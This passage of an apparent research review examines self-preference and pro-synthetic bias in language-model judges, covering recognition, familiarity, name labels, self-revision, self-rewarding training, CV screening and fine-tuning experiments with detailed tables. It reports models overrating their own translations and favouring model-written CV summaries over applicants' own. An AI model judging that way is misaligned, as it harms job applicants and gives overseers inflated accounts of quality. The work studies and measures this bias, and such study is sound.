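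Mahbub and Feng expected the bias to fall further if they removed more of the stylistic difference, so they had each judge paraphrase its opponent's answer to put both answers in the judge's style. Instead, the judges voted for their own wrong answers more often than with the original texts, and their recognition scores rose too. Mahbub and Feng conclude that once the styles match, a judge picks the answer it agrees with.

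Agreement explains why a preference remains, but not why it grew. The judge's paraphrase may have made the opponent's answer worse, because a judge may argue less convincingly than the original for a conclusion it rejects. The human quality check does not rule this out, because it validated only the synonym replacements.

The result also affects how to interpret the recognition scores. The judge had worded both answers, so the content was the main clue to which one was originally its own. A high recognition score may therefore mean only that the judge can tell which conclusion it would have reached. Agreement with an answer's conclusion could then raise both recognition and preference, and produce part of the 0.63 correlation between them.

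Mahbub and Feng swapped the reasons to test wording against agreement. The judge saw its original choice with a reason its opponent had written, and the opponent's choice with a reason the judge had written. The three larger judges became more likely to choose the opponent's correct option when the reason was their own, while the two smaller judges became less likely to. Wording can therefore sometimes outweigh agreement in larger judges.

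A test with programs gave similar results. An outside model rewrote code in a different programming style without changing its output on the test cases. Two Llama judges then recognised their own programs less often in most comparisons. When a judge's own program was wrong, its accuracy rose or stayed the same against every opponent. The programs' logic had not changed, so agreement cannot easily explain the improvement. However, many of the reported percentages are consistent with samples of fewer than 20 programs, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

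Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the judge. They measured attention, the weights a model gives to different parts of its input, in Llama-3.1-8B with and without instruction training. Each model gave more attention to its own answers than the other model did. But they tested only two closely related judges, and both gave more attention to the instruction-trained model's answers. Greater attention to an answer also doesn't show that the judge rates it more highly, and the researchers did not alter the attention to see whether the verdict changed.

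### Belief about authorship

A label naming the model that wrote a text gives the judge another possible reason to favour it. Panickssery and colleagues added the models' names to the summaries, either correctly or swapped. On XSUM, GPT-4's preference score for its own summaries was 0.73 with correct names and 0.32 with swapped names, so the label mattered more than the text. On CNN/DailyMail, the scores were 0.94 and 0.89, so the text mattered more. Swapping the names made almost no difference to Llama 2's scores.

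Real model names also carry reputations. Saraf and colleagues (2025), as reported by Chae and colleagues, found that the label "Claude" raised the scores given by three commercial judges, while the label "Gemini" lowered them, even when Gemini was the judge. A GPT-4 judge that favours a summary labelled "GPT-4" may therefore be responding to the name's reputation rather than recognising the name as its own.

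Chae and colleagues' labels avoid this problem because they name no model, and all ten judges still gave higher ratings to selections labeled as their own. The true author made almost no difference, partly because the researchers had paired selections that the judge rated alike without labels.

In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) changed which model the judge identified itself as. In their main task, a model received a list of positive and negative words instead of text to grade, and had to write one of two names, such as GPT or Gemini, beside each word. On the public chat sites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 gave answers that favoured their own name for 87% to 98% of the words.

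When the researchers used GPT-4o through its API, the preference disappeared, with the model favouring GPT over Claude in 51% of its answers and over Gemini in 53%. They suspected that the model could not identify itself by name without the chat site's hidden instructions. Adding a single line telling it that it was ChatGPT raised the figures to 91% and 94%. When they told it that it was Gemini instead, it favoured GPT over Gemini in only 0.2% of its answers. When Gemini 2.0 Flash was told that it was ChatGPT, its preference for Gemini over GPT mostly disappeared but did not reverse (56%). The effects also appeared with an invented model called Kingo, about which the models could have learned nothing in training.

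Lehr and colleagues then tested whether the models were only reacting to a name in the prompt or were role-playing. The line "You are not ChatGPT" did not produce the same preference for GPT, so mentioning the name was not enough. Added instructions to be neutral and unbiased did not change Gemini's preference, which the researchers take as evidence against role-playing. That inference is less secure, because a model can role-play and still ignore a second instruction. The word task also has no correct answer, so a slight association may decide nearly every word. But the researchers found similar effects when models evaluated job candidates and AI technologies.

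A model's preference for its own name is different from a preference for its own unlabelled text. Name preference requires that the material include a name and that the model take this name to be its own. GPT-4o showed no preference when the second condition was not met. When a judge favours its own unlabelled summaries, the cause must lie in the summaries, and the judge may have no information about its identity. Panickssery and colleagues told their judges only that they were helpful assistants who summarise news. Removing names from a benchmark therefore prevents name preference but not the preference for unlabelled text.

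### What the explanations predict for fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes how predictable a text is to the judge without changing the text, so it can test the familiarity explanation in a way that sorting answers by perplexity cannot. Self-preference here means that the judge prefers its own text to other models' text. The predictions below are for unlabelled texts written before the training.

| Fine-tuning data | If recognition causes the bias | If familiarity causes the bias |
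|---|---|---|
| Human answers | Self-preference falls only if recognition falls | Pro-synthetic bias falls, and self-preference may fall too |
| The judge's own answers | Self-preference stays the same or rises | Self-preference stays the same or rises slightly |
| Answers by several models | Self-preference falls if the judge confuses its own text with theirs | Self-preference falls, but pro-synthetic bias does not |
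| Human-synthetic mixture | Self-preference falls only if recognition falls | Both biases fall |

Training a judge on its own answers can make them only slightly more familiar to it, because their perplexity is already close to the minimum. Training it on human answers can increase their familiarity much more.

If style is the cause, the style of the training answers should matter more than who wrote them. Human answers that a model has rewritten in its own style should affect the judge in much the same way as model-written answers. The effect of style would be hard to distinguish from that of familiarity, since training on a style also makes it more predictable. If agreement is the cause, none of these data sets should have much effect unless the training changes the judge's conclusions. Beliefs about authorship should make no difference if the texts are unlabelled.

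The predictions also depend on whether the judge's own text was written before or after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on human answers changes how a model writes as well as how it judges. Summaries it writes after the training will be in its new style and probably the most familiar to it, so it could still prefer its own text, even though that text is now different.

To separate recognition from familiarity, researchers would need to measure recognition, familiarity and the preference before and after the training. They would also need to test whether the judge can still tell good text from bad, because a judge that has become worse at this may choose almost at random. That would bring its self-preference and its pro-synthetic bias closer to zero, whatever caused them.

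## What does the bias do when models write, revise and select text?

In most of the experiments so far, a judge's verdict only produced a score. In practice, a model often acts on its verdict, for example by replacing its draft with a revision, keeping some of its answers as training data for its successor, or shortlisting a few job applicants. The verdict then determines which texts are kept, and a model that works in a loop goes on to judge the results of its own earlier choices.

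### Revising a draft

In self-revision, a model writes a draft, lists its faults and rewrites it using the list. It then scores the new version and keeps it only if the score is higher than before. The model repeats this for a set number of rounds, usually without an outside check.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, ran this loop for up to ten rounds with six models, including GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 2. They defined self-bias as

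bias = average of (model's score for its own text − true quality of that text).

The main task was to translate 100 sentences each from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo into English. A translation lost one point for each minor error and five for each major one, down to a minimum of −25. The researchers used scores from BLEURT, a program that compares a translation with a human reference, as the true quality and rescaled them to the same range.

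All six models overrated their own translations, and the bias grew as they revised. A graduate student also marked 50 Yoruba translations by each of three models, before the first revision and after the tenth. Measured against the student's marks, the bias rose from 8.1 to 14.6 points for GPT-4, from 9.6 to 17.6 for Gemini and from 19.6 to 21.9 for GPT-3.5, though the translations had not measurably improved.

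In one example, the Yoruba sentence says that some mice used to be diabetic and no longer are. GPT-4 wrote that four rats without diabetes had developed it, and scored this translation at −11, as the human marker did. After two revisions, the translation still said the rats had diabetes, but GPT-4 gave it a perfect 0, while the human score was again −11. A separate scoring program rated the revisions as increasingly fluent and easy to understand, so the revision process seems to have improved the English without correcting the mistakes.

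Revision did help on a task where faults are easier to spot. When GPT-3.5 had to write a text containing about 30 given words, about 2% of its first drafts included them all, and about 20% did by the fifth round of revision. The model's own estimate of its progress rose much faster.

### Is this self-preference?

These figures show that models overrate their own text, but the models may be lenient toward all text. The main experiment did not test this because it included no translations by anyone else.

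A simpler explanation for the growth of the bias is that the model selects revisions using an unreliable score. Suppose every version of a translation deserves a score of −11, and a judge that is fair on average gives each one either −6 or −16, with equal probability. The first draft gets −11 on average, so the bias is zero. But the model keeps a revision only when its score is higher, and after ten revisions the chance that no version has received a −6 is 1 in 2,048. The surviving text therefore almost certainly has a score of −6, which is 5 points too high. This kind of selection is enough to produce a growing bias, whoever wrote the text. It cannot explain the bias in the first drafts, which was already large. The most likely cause of that bias is poor comprehension, since a model that misinterprets a Yoruba sentence will not detect the errors in its translation.

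A smaller test comes closer to measuring self-preference. Wenda Xu and colleagues took 100 translations that GPT-4 and Gemini had underrated, all from an outside system, and had each model paraphrase them in its own style. The bias then rose for all the models tested. But the paraphrases were worse than the originals, so a judge that failed to detect the decline would also show a higher bias. Still, the models rated the paraphrases as improvements, which suggests that a familiar style contributed.

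Outside feedback reduced the bias. The researchers replaced the model's list of faults with one from InstructScore, a program that identifies the location, type and severity of each error but doesn't correct it. The translations then improved over five rounds, and the human score in the mice example rose from −11 to −1. The result shows that models can use accurate criticism. However, InstructScore had access to the reference translation. An ordinary outside judge would have no reference and might make the same mistakes as the writer.

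The study also found less bias in the largest Llama 2 model than in the two smaller ones. The scale may explain part of this difference, because its maximum is 0, so a translation worth −5 can be overrated by at most 5 points, and larger models usually translate better. Later work by Mahbub and Feng suggests the opposite pattern. On questions with known answers, they compared how often each model actually beat the others with how often it judged that it had. Strong models such as DeepSeek-V3 overestimated how often they won, while weaker models underestimated it.

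A more direct test of self-revision is whether a model resists a correction because it wrote the draft. In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026), Guey and Bougault offered models fixes that a program had verified as correct, and compared a model that had written the draft with a fresh one. According to Żatuchin, they found no self-preference in four mid-tier model families, although the test could have missed effects below 13 percentage points. This design separates the effect of authorship from that of poor judgement, which the 2024 study could not do. But it used instructions that a program can check, and a model may favour its own draft more when nobody can prove that the correction is right.

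Self-revision can also fail in the opposite direction, when a model abandons its own answer too readily. *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs' Intrinsic Self-Correction* (2025) reports that models asked to correct themselves without outside feedback waver between answers, even on simple factual questions. Self-preference does not easily explain this behaviour. Overall, there is much stronger evidence that unaided self-revision is unreliable than that self-preference is the cause.

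### Training on self-judged answers

A developer can make the effect of a verdict permanent by training a model on it. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) describes the usual loop, in which a model writes several answers to each prompt, judges them, and is then trained on its own verdicts with direct preference optimisation. The updated model starts the next round. Developers hope the model gets better at both writing and judging each time.

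In the ideal case, this kind of training changes the probability of each answer as follows:

new probability ∝ old probability · exp(judge's score / β),

where β sets how far the model may move from its starting point. If the score reflects quality plus a taste for, say, numbered lists, the training rewards both. Suppose that answers with and without lists are equally good and equally common, and that the judge's taste doubles the odds of a list in each round. The share of answers with lists then goes from 50% to 67%, 80% and 89% in three rounds, with no gain in quality.

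The same model writes all the candidates in this loop, so a judge that simply favoured its own text would favour them all equally. Only a preference for certain features of the text can be passed on, and familiarity is an obvious possibility. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses the purest version, in which an answer's score is the log-probability that the model assigns to it. With β = 1, the formula above squares the old probabilities. Two answers with probabilities of 60% and 40% move to about 69% and 31% after one round, and to about 83% and 17% after two. Each round makes the model more likely to give the answer it already favoured, which helps when that answer is usually right and entrenches the error when it is not.

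Wenda Xu and colleagues measured the selection step by having three open models each choose the best of their own translations. As the number of candidates rose from 1 to 32, the bias of the chosen translation rose from 8.8 to 20.9 points for Llama 2 7B, from 12.4 to 18.5 for Mixtral and from 14.8 to 18.5 for DeepSeekMoE. As in the revision loop, picking the highest of many unreliable scores would raise the bias anyway, but a successor model would still learn from the overrated translations.

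The researchers did not train that successor, so the claim that it inherits the judge's preferences is an inference from how the training works. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) gives some indirect support. It links the biases of models trained on preference data to skews in that data, but those biases do not include self-preference. Other experiments have directly measured a related effect called preference leakage, in which a judge favours models trained on its own output or a related model's.

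### Choosing an item by its description

When a model recommends a product or a paper, it is choosing the thing described, and good prose is only weak evidence that a product is good. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025), which reports the experiment Żatuchin re-analysed, tested whether models choose differently when another model has written the description. An early version of the study, *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito and colleagues, 2024), gives the wording of two prompts. In one, the model had to choose between two products for a client who wanted a decision even if they were more or less functionally identical. In the other, it had to choose which of two papers would be more appropriate for a literature review.

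The researchers tried to keep the content of each pair the same. For products, GPT-4 turned the human description into a plain list of features, and the models wrote from that list and the product's title. For papers, the models received the full text without the abstract, along with a length limit, because their abstracts otherwise came out two to three times as long as the human ones. The control was weaker for films because the models received only the title and year. They wrote the plot summaries from memory, so the summaries may have differed in content from the human ones.

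To check quality, 13 research assistants, six for each kind of item, made the same choices without knowing who had written each description. They saw descriptions by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 only.

| Item | Writer | People chose the machine-described item | Models chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
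| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

The evidence of bias is strong for products, where people tended to prefer the human descriptions and models strongly preferred the model-written ones. For papers and films, people also tended to choose the items that GPT-4 had described, so some of the models' preference may be deserved. With GPT-3.5's film summaries, there was no gap between people's and models' preferences. Laurito and colleagues call the human comparison preliminary. It used only six people, who could say they had no preference, an option the models did not have.

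Position bias probably makes the models' preference look weaker than it is. In the runs that recorded positions, Żatuchin found that the order of the two texts decided a median of 40% of items, and those items pull the percentages towards 50%.

The experiment shows a preference for machine text in general, since Żatuchin found no detectable extra preference for a model's own descriptions. He also cites a study by Wu and colleagues of what AI search engines favour in web pages. In that study, Gemini, GPT and Claude shared 79% to 84% of the rules that described their preferences.

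Nobody told the models who had written the texts. Yu (2025) therefore objects in a published letter, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, that the effect may not come from recognising machine authorship. Laurito and colleagues themselves acknowledge that machine prose may benefit from lacking the signs of class or nationality that count against some human writers.

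Experiments with labels support Yu's caution. Princeton Center for Digital Humanities' *everyone prefers human writers even ai* (2025) describes one in which 556 people and a panel of models judged which of two texts better captured a particular style. The researchers sometimes gave the texts false labels. Both groups favoured text labelled as human-written, and the models' bias was 2.5 times as strong as the people's. So a model may prefer unlabelled machine prose but rate the same prose lower when it is labelled as machine-written.

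### Screening CVs

The bias can do more harm when the text describes a person. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) used 2,245 CVs written by people before language models became common. Each of nine models read a CV without its opening summary and wrote a new summary of 30 to 80 words. The same model then saw only its own summary and the applicant's, and picked the stronger candidate.

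The bias is the difference between how often a judge picks its own summary and how often it picks the human one. Without correction for quality, it was between 26 and 98 percentage points for eight of the nine models. After the researchers used a regression to adjust for length, tone, grammar and overlap with the rest of the CV, the bias was still 67 to 82 points for six models, with GPT-4o the highest. At 82 points, GPT-4o would pick its own summary in 91% of pairs and the applicant's in 9%. An earlier abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025), gave a range of 68% to 88%. The smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, showed no significant bias.

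But the two summaries often contained different information. In one of the paper's examples, the applicant writes about having a friendly attitude and wanting a job in customer service, while the models' summaries of the same CV mention a degree, a second language and high customer satisfaction. A judge that sees only these summaries and is told to consider skills and experience has good reason to pick the models' version. Adjusting for style and overlap can only partly correct for this.

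A second version of the experiment deals with the problem better by having the models only polish the applicant's own summary, with instructions to add and remove nothing. Applying the paper's formula to the published coefficients gives a bias of 47 to 69 points for the same six models, with GPT-4o's falling from 82 to 49. A substantial preference therefore remains when the facts are supposed to be the same, though polishing may make a summary clearer.

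Human judgements also suggest that quality does not fully explain the models' preference for their own text. Eighteen people each compared 30 pairs of summaries from the original experiment, with three people for every combination of sources. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B consistently chose their own summaries over human ones, even where people thought the human summary was better.

These results do not separate self-preference from pro-synthetic bias, because no judge compared a human summary with one by another model. The comparisons between models are more informative. The following values come from the regression coefficients, and a negative value means the judge preferred its opponent's summaries.

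| Judge | Opponent | New summaries | Polished summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | 12 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | −18 | −21 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Llama-3.3-70B | 16 | 8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | DeepSeek-V3 | 2 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | −25 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | GPT-4o | −3 | 33 |

Jiannan Xu and colleagues describe DeepSeek-V3 as the most consistent case of self-preference. But GPT-4o prefers DeepSeek's summaries to its own by about as much as DeepSeek does, so the two judges mostly agree about whose summaries are better. GPT-4o and Llama also mostly agree about each other's summaries. DeepSeek and Llama are the only pair in which each judge prefers its own text, and the preference is small. The comparison is rough because the estimates for each judge come from a separate regression, but it suggests that most of the bias against human summaries is pro-synthetic bias,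 a preference for model-written text in general.

To estimate the consequences for hiring, the researchers simulated shortlists in 24 occupations. In each run, five candidates each had two summaries, one written by a human and one by the judge model, and the judge chose four of the ten. An unbiased judge would choose two of each kind on average. Applicants who used the judge's model were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, with the largest advantages in fields such as sales and accounting and the smallest in fields such as agriculture. If the 60% is a relative increase, the judge's own summaries took about 2.5 of the four places on average. But the paper elsewhere uses "more likely" for a difference in percentage points, and if it does so here, the advantage would be larger.

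The simulation has the same limits as the main experiment. It compares the judge's own summaries only with human ones, so it cannot show that an applicant gains by choosing the employer's model over another one. A real screening tool would also read the whole CV, including the work history, which is the same whoever wrote the summary.

The researchers tried two remedies with the original summaries. Telling the judges not to consider or infer whether a human or an AI had written the text reduced the bias from 79 to 30 points for Llama-3.3-70B, but only from 82 to 61 for GPT-4o and from 72 to 60 for DeepSeek-V3. Taking a majority vote between each judge and two small Llama models with little or no bias reduced it to between 23 and 30 points for all three judges.

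Much of the drop in bias under the majority vote may come from the small models' poor judgement. If they chose at random, they would together outvote the main judge a quarter of the time, which alone would halve GPT-4o's bias from 82 to 41 points. It would also halve the influence of the judge's correct preferences. The researchers reported how far the bias fell, but not whether the panel could still recognise the better summary.

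## What happened when judges were fine-tuned on human, single-source and multi-source data?

Fine-tuning changes the judge itself, unlike telling it to ignore authorship or outvoting it with other models. Developers often fine-tune models for reasons unrelated to judging, such as adapting a released model to their customers' questions. Schaffelder and Gatt tested whether the source of the training answers affects how strongly the fine-tuned model favours its own text.

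The experiment grew out of research on model collapse, the loss of variety in a model's output when it is trained on model-written text. Such training changes how predictable different texts are to the model, and Wataoka and colleagues had linked self-preference to predictability, so the training data might also affect the bias. Schaffelder (2025) first investigated this in *Exploring the Influence of Synthetic Training Data Diversity on the Behavior*, a master's thesis that Gatt supervised at Utrecht University. Schaffelder and Gatt published the final version of their joint paper in July 2026.

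### Who wrote the training answers

The questions and the human answers come from Databricks-Dolly-15K, which Databricks compiled in 2023. According to Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023), the company wanted training data made without ChatGPT, so it made a game of having employees submit examples and edit one another's. Nearly 5,000 employees in 40 countries took part. Search Engine Journal adds that Databricks did not scrape web forums or Reddit. The company's chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, acknowledged that his workforce does not represent the world's population. The "human data" in this experiment is therefore the edited writing of one technology company's staff, and other human writing might have a different effect.

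Schaffelder and Gatt set aside about 1,500 of the 15,011 questions for testing and used the other 13,500 for training. They collected answers to the training questions from 12 models in three size classes.

| Size class | Llama-3.1 model | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 8B | Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B, Falcon3-10B |
| Medium | 70B | Qwen2.5-72B, Mistral Large (123B), Command R+ (104B) |
| Large | 405B | Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 |

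For each single-source set, the Llama model in a size class answered all the questions. For each multi-source set, the researchers randomly split the questions into four equal parts, and each of the four models in the class answered one part, about 3,375 questions. Llama therefore wrote a quarter of the answers in every multi-source set. With the human answers, this gives seven data sets with the same questions.

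Llama models wrote all the single-source sets. The small single-source set contained the 8B judge's own answers, and the medium one contained the 70B judge's own answers. When the 70B judge was trained on the small or large set, the answers came from a smaller or larger Llama model. No single-source set came from another model family, such as Qwen, so the multi-source sets differ from the single-source sets in both the number of writers and the share of Llama text.

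The human answers are also shorter, with a median of 44 tokens, compared with 183 for Llama-3.1-8B and 222 for Qwen2.5-7B. Based on average lengths, the human set contains about 1.1 million tokens of answers and the small single-source set about 3.3 million, so the judges fine-tuned on human data were trained on only about a third as much answer text. The human answers also repeat their wording less. On a scale from 0 to 100, where a higher score means less repetition within an answer, they scored 89, the small Llama model 76, and the other three small models between 83 and 86. Longer answers have more room for repetition, which probably accounts for part of this difference.

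### Training and test

The researchers fine-tuned the 8B model on three data sets (human, small single-source and small multi-source) and the 70B model on all seven. With the two untuned models, this gave 12 judges. All the training runs used low-rank adaptation with the same settings and went through the data three times. The training examples were questions with answers, and none asked the model to compare two texts. Any change in how a model judged was therefore a side effect of learning to answer questions differently.

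In the test, each judge made 2,000 pairwise choices between summaries of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles. The 8B judges compared summaries by people and the four small models, and the 70B judges compared summaries by people and the four medium models. Because the sets of summaries differ, the SPB scores of the 8B and 70B judges are not directly comparable.

The Llama summaries came from the released model, before any fine-tuning. For a fine-tuned judge, "its own text" therefore means the original model's text, so the test would not detect a preference for the judge's new style.

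But because every judge in a size class read the same summaries, any change in preference after fine-tuning must come from the judge, not from the quality of the summaries. The untuned judges' preference for Llama's summaries may still be partly deserved, since the experiment has no gold judgement to compare it with.

### Self-preference after fine-tuning

The SPB score is the judge's mean preference score for Llama's summaries minus its mean score for the other models' summaries. It fell after fine-tuning on each data set.

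| Fine-tuning data | 8B judge | 70B judge |
|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | 0.258 | 0.238 |
| Single-source, small | 0.193 | 0.122 |
| Multi-source, small | 0.159 | 0.115 |
| Single-source, medium | – | 0.179 |
| Multi-source, medium | – | 0.126 |
| Single-source, large | – | 0.149 |
| Multi-source, large | – | 0.122 |
| Human | −0.013 | 0.060 |

These scores are easier to interpret when converted into a preference against a single opponent. Let a be the judge's average preference score for Llama's summaries when the opponent is another model. Let h be its average score for Llama's summaries when the opponent is a person, and g the same for the other models' summaries. Each writer's mean covers four opponents, and the two scores in a pair add up to 1, which gives

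SPB score = (a − 0.5) + (h − g) / 4.

If the judge prefers Llama's summaries and the other models' summaries to human ones about equally strongly, the second term disappears. The untuned 8B judge's 0.258 then corresponds to a preference score of about 0.76 for Llama's summary over another model's. This score falls to about 0.69 after single-source training, 0.66 after multi-source training and 0.49 after training on human answers, which is practically no preference. Training on human answers reduced the 70B judge's score from about 0.74 to 0.56.

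Fine-tuning on human data reduced self-preference bias by far the most in both judges. It eliminated the bias in the 8B judge, while the 70B judge's score fell by three quarters but remained positive. The claim in one of the paper's headings that human data "eliminates" the bias is therefore true only of the 8B judge.

More surprisingly, single-source training on a judge's own answers lowered the score by a quarter for both the 8B judge and the 70B judge (with the medium set), though it might be expected to reinforce the judge's preferences. Training the 70B judge on answers by the smaller Llama model roughly halved its score. Variety and human authorship therefore can't explain the whole fall after multi-source or human training, because part of it also occurs with text that has neither.

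Multi-source data gave a lower score than single-source data in all four comparisons, but the differences are small, ranging from 0.007 with the small models' answers and the 70B judge to 0.053 with the medium models' answers. The paper reports a single score for each combination, without intervals or significance tests, so it is unclear how much the scores would change with other articles or a repeated training run. If the source made no difference and the comparisons were independent, multi-source data would still score lower in all four one time in 16. The comparisons are not fully independent, since three involve the same 70B model and the same summaries.

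Schaffelder and Gatt rank multi-source data second after human data in their abstract, but when discussing the scores they describe it as only marginally more effective than single-source data. Schaffelder was more cautious in the abstract of the thesis, describing interactions between source diversity and model size with "varying implications" for self-preference. There is much better support for ranking human data first, because its score differs from that of the best synthetic set by 0.172 for the 8B judge and 0.055 for the 70B judge.

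### Preference for model-written text

Pro-synthetic bias, the mean preference score of all model-written summaries minus that of the human ones, changed in a different way.

| Fine-tuning data | 8B judge | 70B judge |
|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | 0.558 | 0.620 |
| Single-source, small | 0.368 | 0.598 |
| Multi-source, small | 0.309 | 0.488 |
| Single-source, medium | – | 0.613 |
| Multi-source, medium | – | 0.608 |
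| Single-source, large | – | 0.613 |
| Multi-source, large | – | 0.613 |
| Human | −0.013 | 0.498 |

The five writers' mean preference scores always average 0.5, so the mean score of the human summaries follows directly from the bias:

human score = 0.5 − 0.8 · pro-synthetic bias.

The untuned 70B judge's score for human summaries was 0.004, and its bias of 0.620 was close to the maximum of 0.625. Training on 13,500 human answers raised that score only to 0.10, so the judge still strongly disfavoured human summaries. The same data raised the 8B judge's score for human summaries from 0.05 to 0.51 and removed its bias completely.

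The 70B results suggest that the two biases are at least partly separate. Fine-tuning on human data reduced this judge's SPB score by 75% but its pro-synthetic bias by only 20%. The pro-synthetic bias may have fallen less because the human summaries are worse than the models', in which case a capable judge should keep rejecting them regardless of its training data. The experiment cannot test this without a gold judgement.

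According to the paper's discussion, human data reduced pro-synthetic bias the most, followed closely by data from small models. For the 70B judge, however, the multi-source set from small models reduced the bias to 0.488, slightly below the 0.498 reached with human data. A difference of 0.010 means little in a single run, but the similar results are remarkable because the multi-source set contains no human text. The multi-source sets from medium and large models had almost no effect, nor did any of the single-source sets.

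The 8B judge's bias also fell by a third when it was fine-tuned only on its own answers. The mean score for human summaries rose from 0.05 to 0.21, even though this training exposed the judge to no additional human writing.

### Did human text become more familiar?

If familiarity causes the bias, a judge should favour human summaries more when training makes human text easier for it to predict. Schaffelder and Gatt measured the judges' perplexity on the human answers to the roughly 1,500 test questions, which none of the judges had seen in training.

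The researchers removed outliers before calculating these means because a few extreme values would have dominated them. One human training answer had a perplexity of 3.9 billion for the untuned 8B model, although the median for the human answers was 7.04.

| Fine-tuning data | 8B model on human text | 70B model on human text |
|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | 8.33 | 5.94 |
| Single-source, small | 11.04 | 6.88 |
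| Multi-source, small | 6.88 | 5.11 |
| Single-source, medium | – | 5.86 |
| Multi-source, medium | – | 4.42 |
| Single-source, large | – | 5.71 |
| Multi-source, large | – | 4.86 |
| Human | 4.34 | 3.68 |

Fine-tuning on human data made human text much more familiar to the judges. Multi-source data also made it more familiar, in all four cases. Single-source data from the small Llama model made it less familiar to both judges, while the medium and large single-source sets made no statistically significant difference. The researchers conclude that answers by several models are a better substitute for human data than answers by one model.

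For the 8B judge, the results after multi-source and human training fit the familiarity explanation, since human text became more predictable and pro-synthetic bias fell. The single-source result contradicts it. Perplexity on human text rose from 8.33 to 11.04, so the bias against human summaries should have grown, but it fell from 0.558 to 0.368. The SPB score also fell.

The 70B judge's results don't fit the explanation any better. Its perplexity on human text was lower after training on multi-source answers from the medium models than on those from the small models (4.42 compared with 5.11), yet its pro-synthetic bias was higher (0.608 compared with 0.488). Training on the large multi-source set also clearly reduced perplexity, from 5.94 to 4.86, but the bias hardly changed.

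Perplexity on human text is only indirect evidence about the SPB score, which compares Llama's summaries with summaries by other models. More direct evidence would be whether training narrowed the gap in the judge's familiarity with these two kinds of text, but the researchers measured that gap only before fine-tuning. The untuned 70B model, for instance, had a median perplexity of 1.21 on its own answers and between 1.97 and 2.36 on those of the other three medium models. All the perplexity measurements also used answers to everyday questions, which a judge may find more or less predictable than news summaries.

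Even so, familiarity doesn't easily explain why the SPB score fell after a judge trained on its own answers. In principle, training a model on random samples of its own output changes nothing on average, because each answer appears as often as the model's probabilities already imply. Schaffelder and Gatt, however, sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely tokens even more likely, and excluded the least likely tokens at each step. Training on these answers should make the model's most probable wording even more probable. Llama's text would become slightly more familiar to it, so self-preference should have stayed the same or risen unless the familiarity of the other models' text increased by at least as much.

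The recognition explanation leads to the same prediction and has the same problem. The experiment cannot test it further, because the researchers did not ask the judges to identify their own summaries.

### How far the training moved each model

A second set of perplexities fits the SPB scores much better. Schaffelder and Gatt had each fine-tuned model answer the test questions, then measured how predictable the answers were to the untuned model. A high value means the training moved the model's writing far from what it used to produce. They collected these figures to study model collapse and did not compare them with the SPB scores case by case. Here are both measures for the 70B model, in order of perplexity.

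| Fine-tuning data | Perplexity of the new answers for the untuned model | SPB score |
|---|---|---|
| Single-source, medium (its own answers) | 1.15 | 0.179 |
| Single-source, large | 1.17 | 0.149 |
| Multi-source, medium | 1.26 | 0.126 |
| Single-source, small | 1.27 | 0.122 |
| Multi-source, small | 1.38 | 0.115 |
| Multi-source, large | 1.42 | 0.122 |
| Human | 2.41 | 0.060 |

The further training moved a model's writing, the lower its SPB score, with one small exception. The rank correlation between the two measures is −0.94. The SPB score's rank correlation with perplexity on human text is only 0.50, which could easily be chance with seven judges. The three fine-tuned 8B judges also scored lower the further their writing moved, with perplexities of 1.26, 1.38 and 2.68 and SPB scores of 0.193, 0.159 and −0.013.

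This comparison would also explain why single-source data from the small Llama model reduced the 70B judge's SPB score almost as much as the multi-source sets did. The small model's answers moved the 70B model's writing about as far (1.27) as the answers of four medium models did (1.26). If the reduction depends on this distance, variety of sources matters mainly because text by other developers' models tends to be further from Llama's own. The gap between single-source and multi-source data was largest with the medium models, where the single source was the judge itself.

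The untuned 70B model does not fit the pattern. The perplexity of its own test answers is 1.20, between the values for the judges tuned on the large single-source and medium multi-source sets, but its SPB score of 0.238 is far higher than either of theirs. Any fine-tuning therefore seems to reduce the preference, and training that changes the model's writing more seems to reduce it more. This still needs to be tested because the comparison includes so few judges.

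The pattern also has two possible causes. Fine-tuning may have changed a judge's preferences along with its writing, so that it no longer favours the style it had before. Or fine-tuning may have damaged the judges' ability to compare texts, with the greatest damage in those whose writing changed most.

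## Did the fine-tuning remove the bias or weaken the judge?

Removing the bias and weakening the judge would both bring the SPB scores closer to zero, so those scores can't be used to tell which happened. Schaffelder and Gatt do not consider the possibility of a weakened judge, but an appendix to their paper gives each judge's preference score for every writer. A judge that has only stopped favouring Llama should still score some writers higher than others, while one that can no longer compare texts should give them all about the same score.

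### The 8B judge scores every writer the same

These are the 8B judges' mean preference scores for the five writers, with a column for each kind of fine-tuning data.

| Summary writer | None (untuned) | Single-source | Multi-source | Human data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
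| Falcon3-10B | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| People | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.51 |

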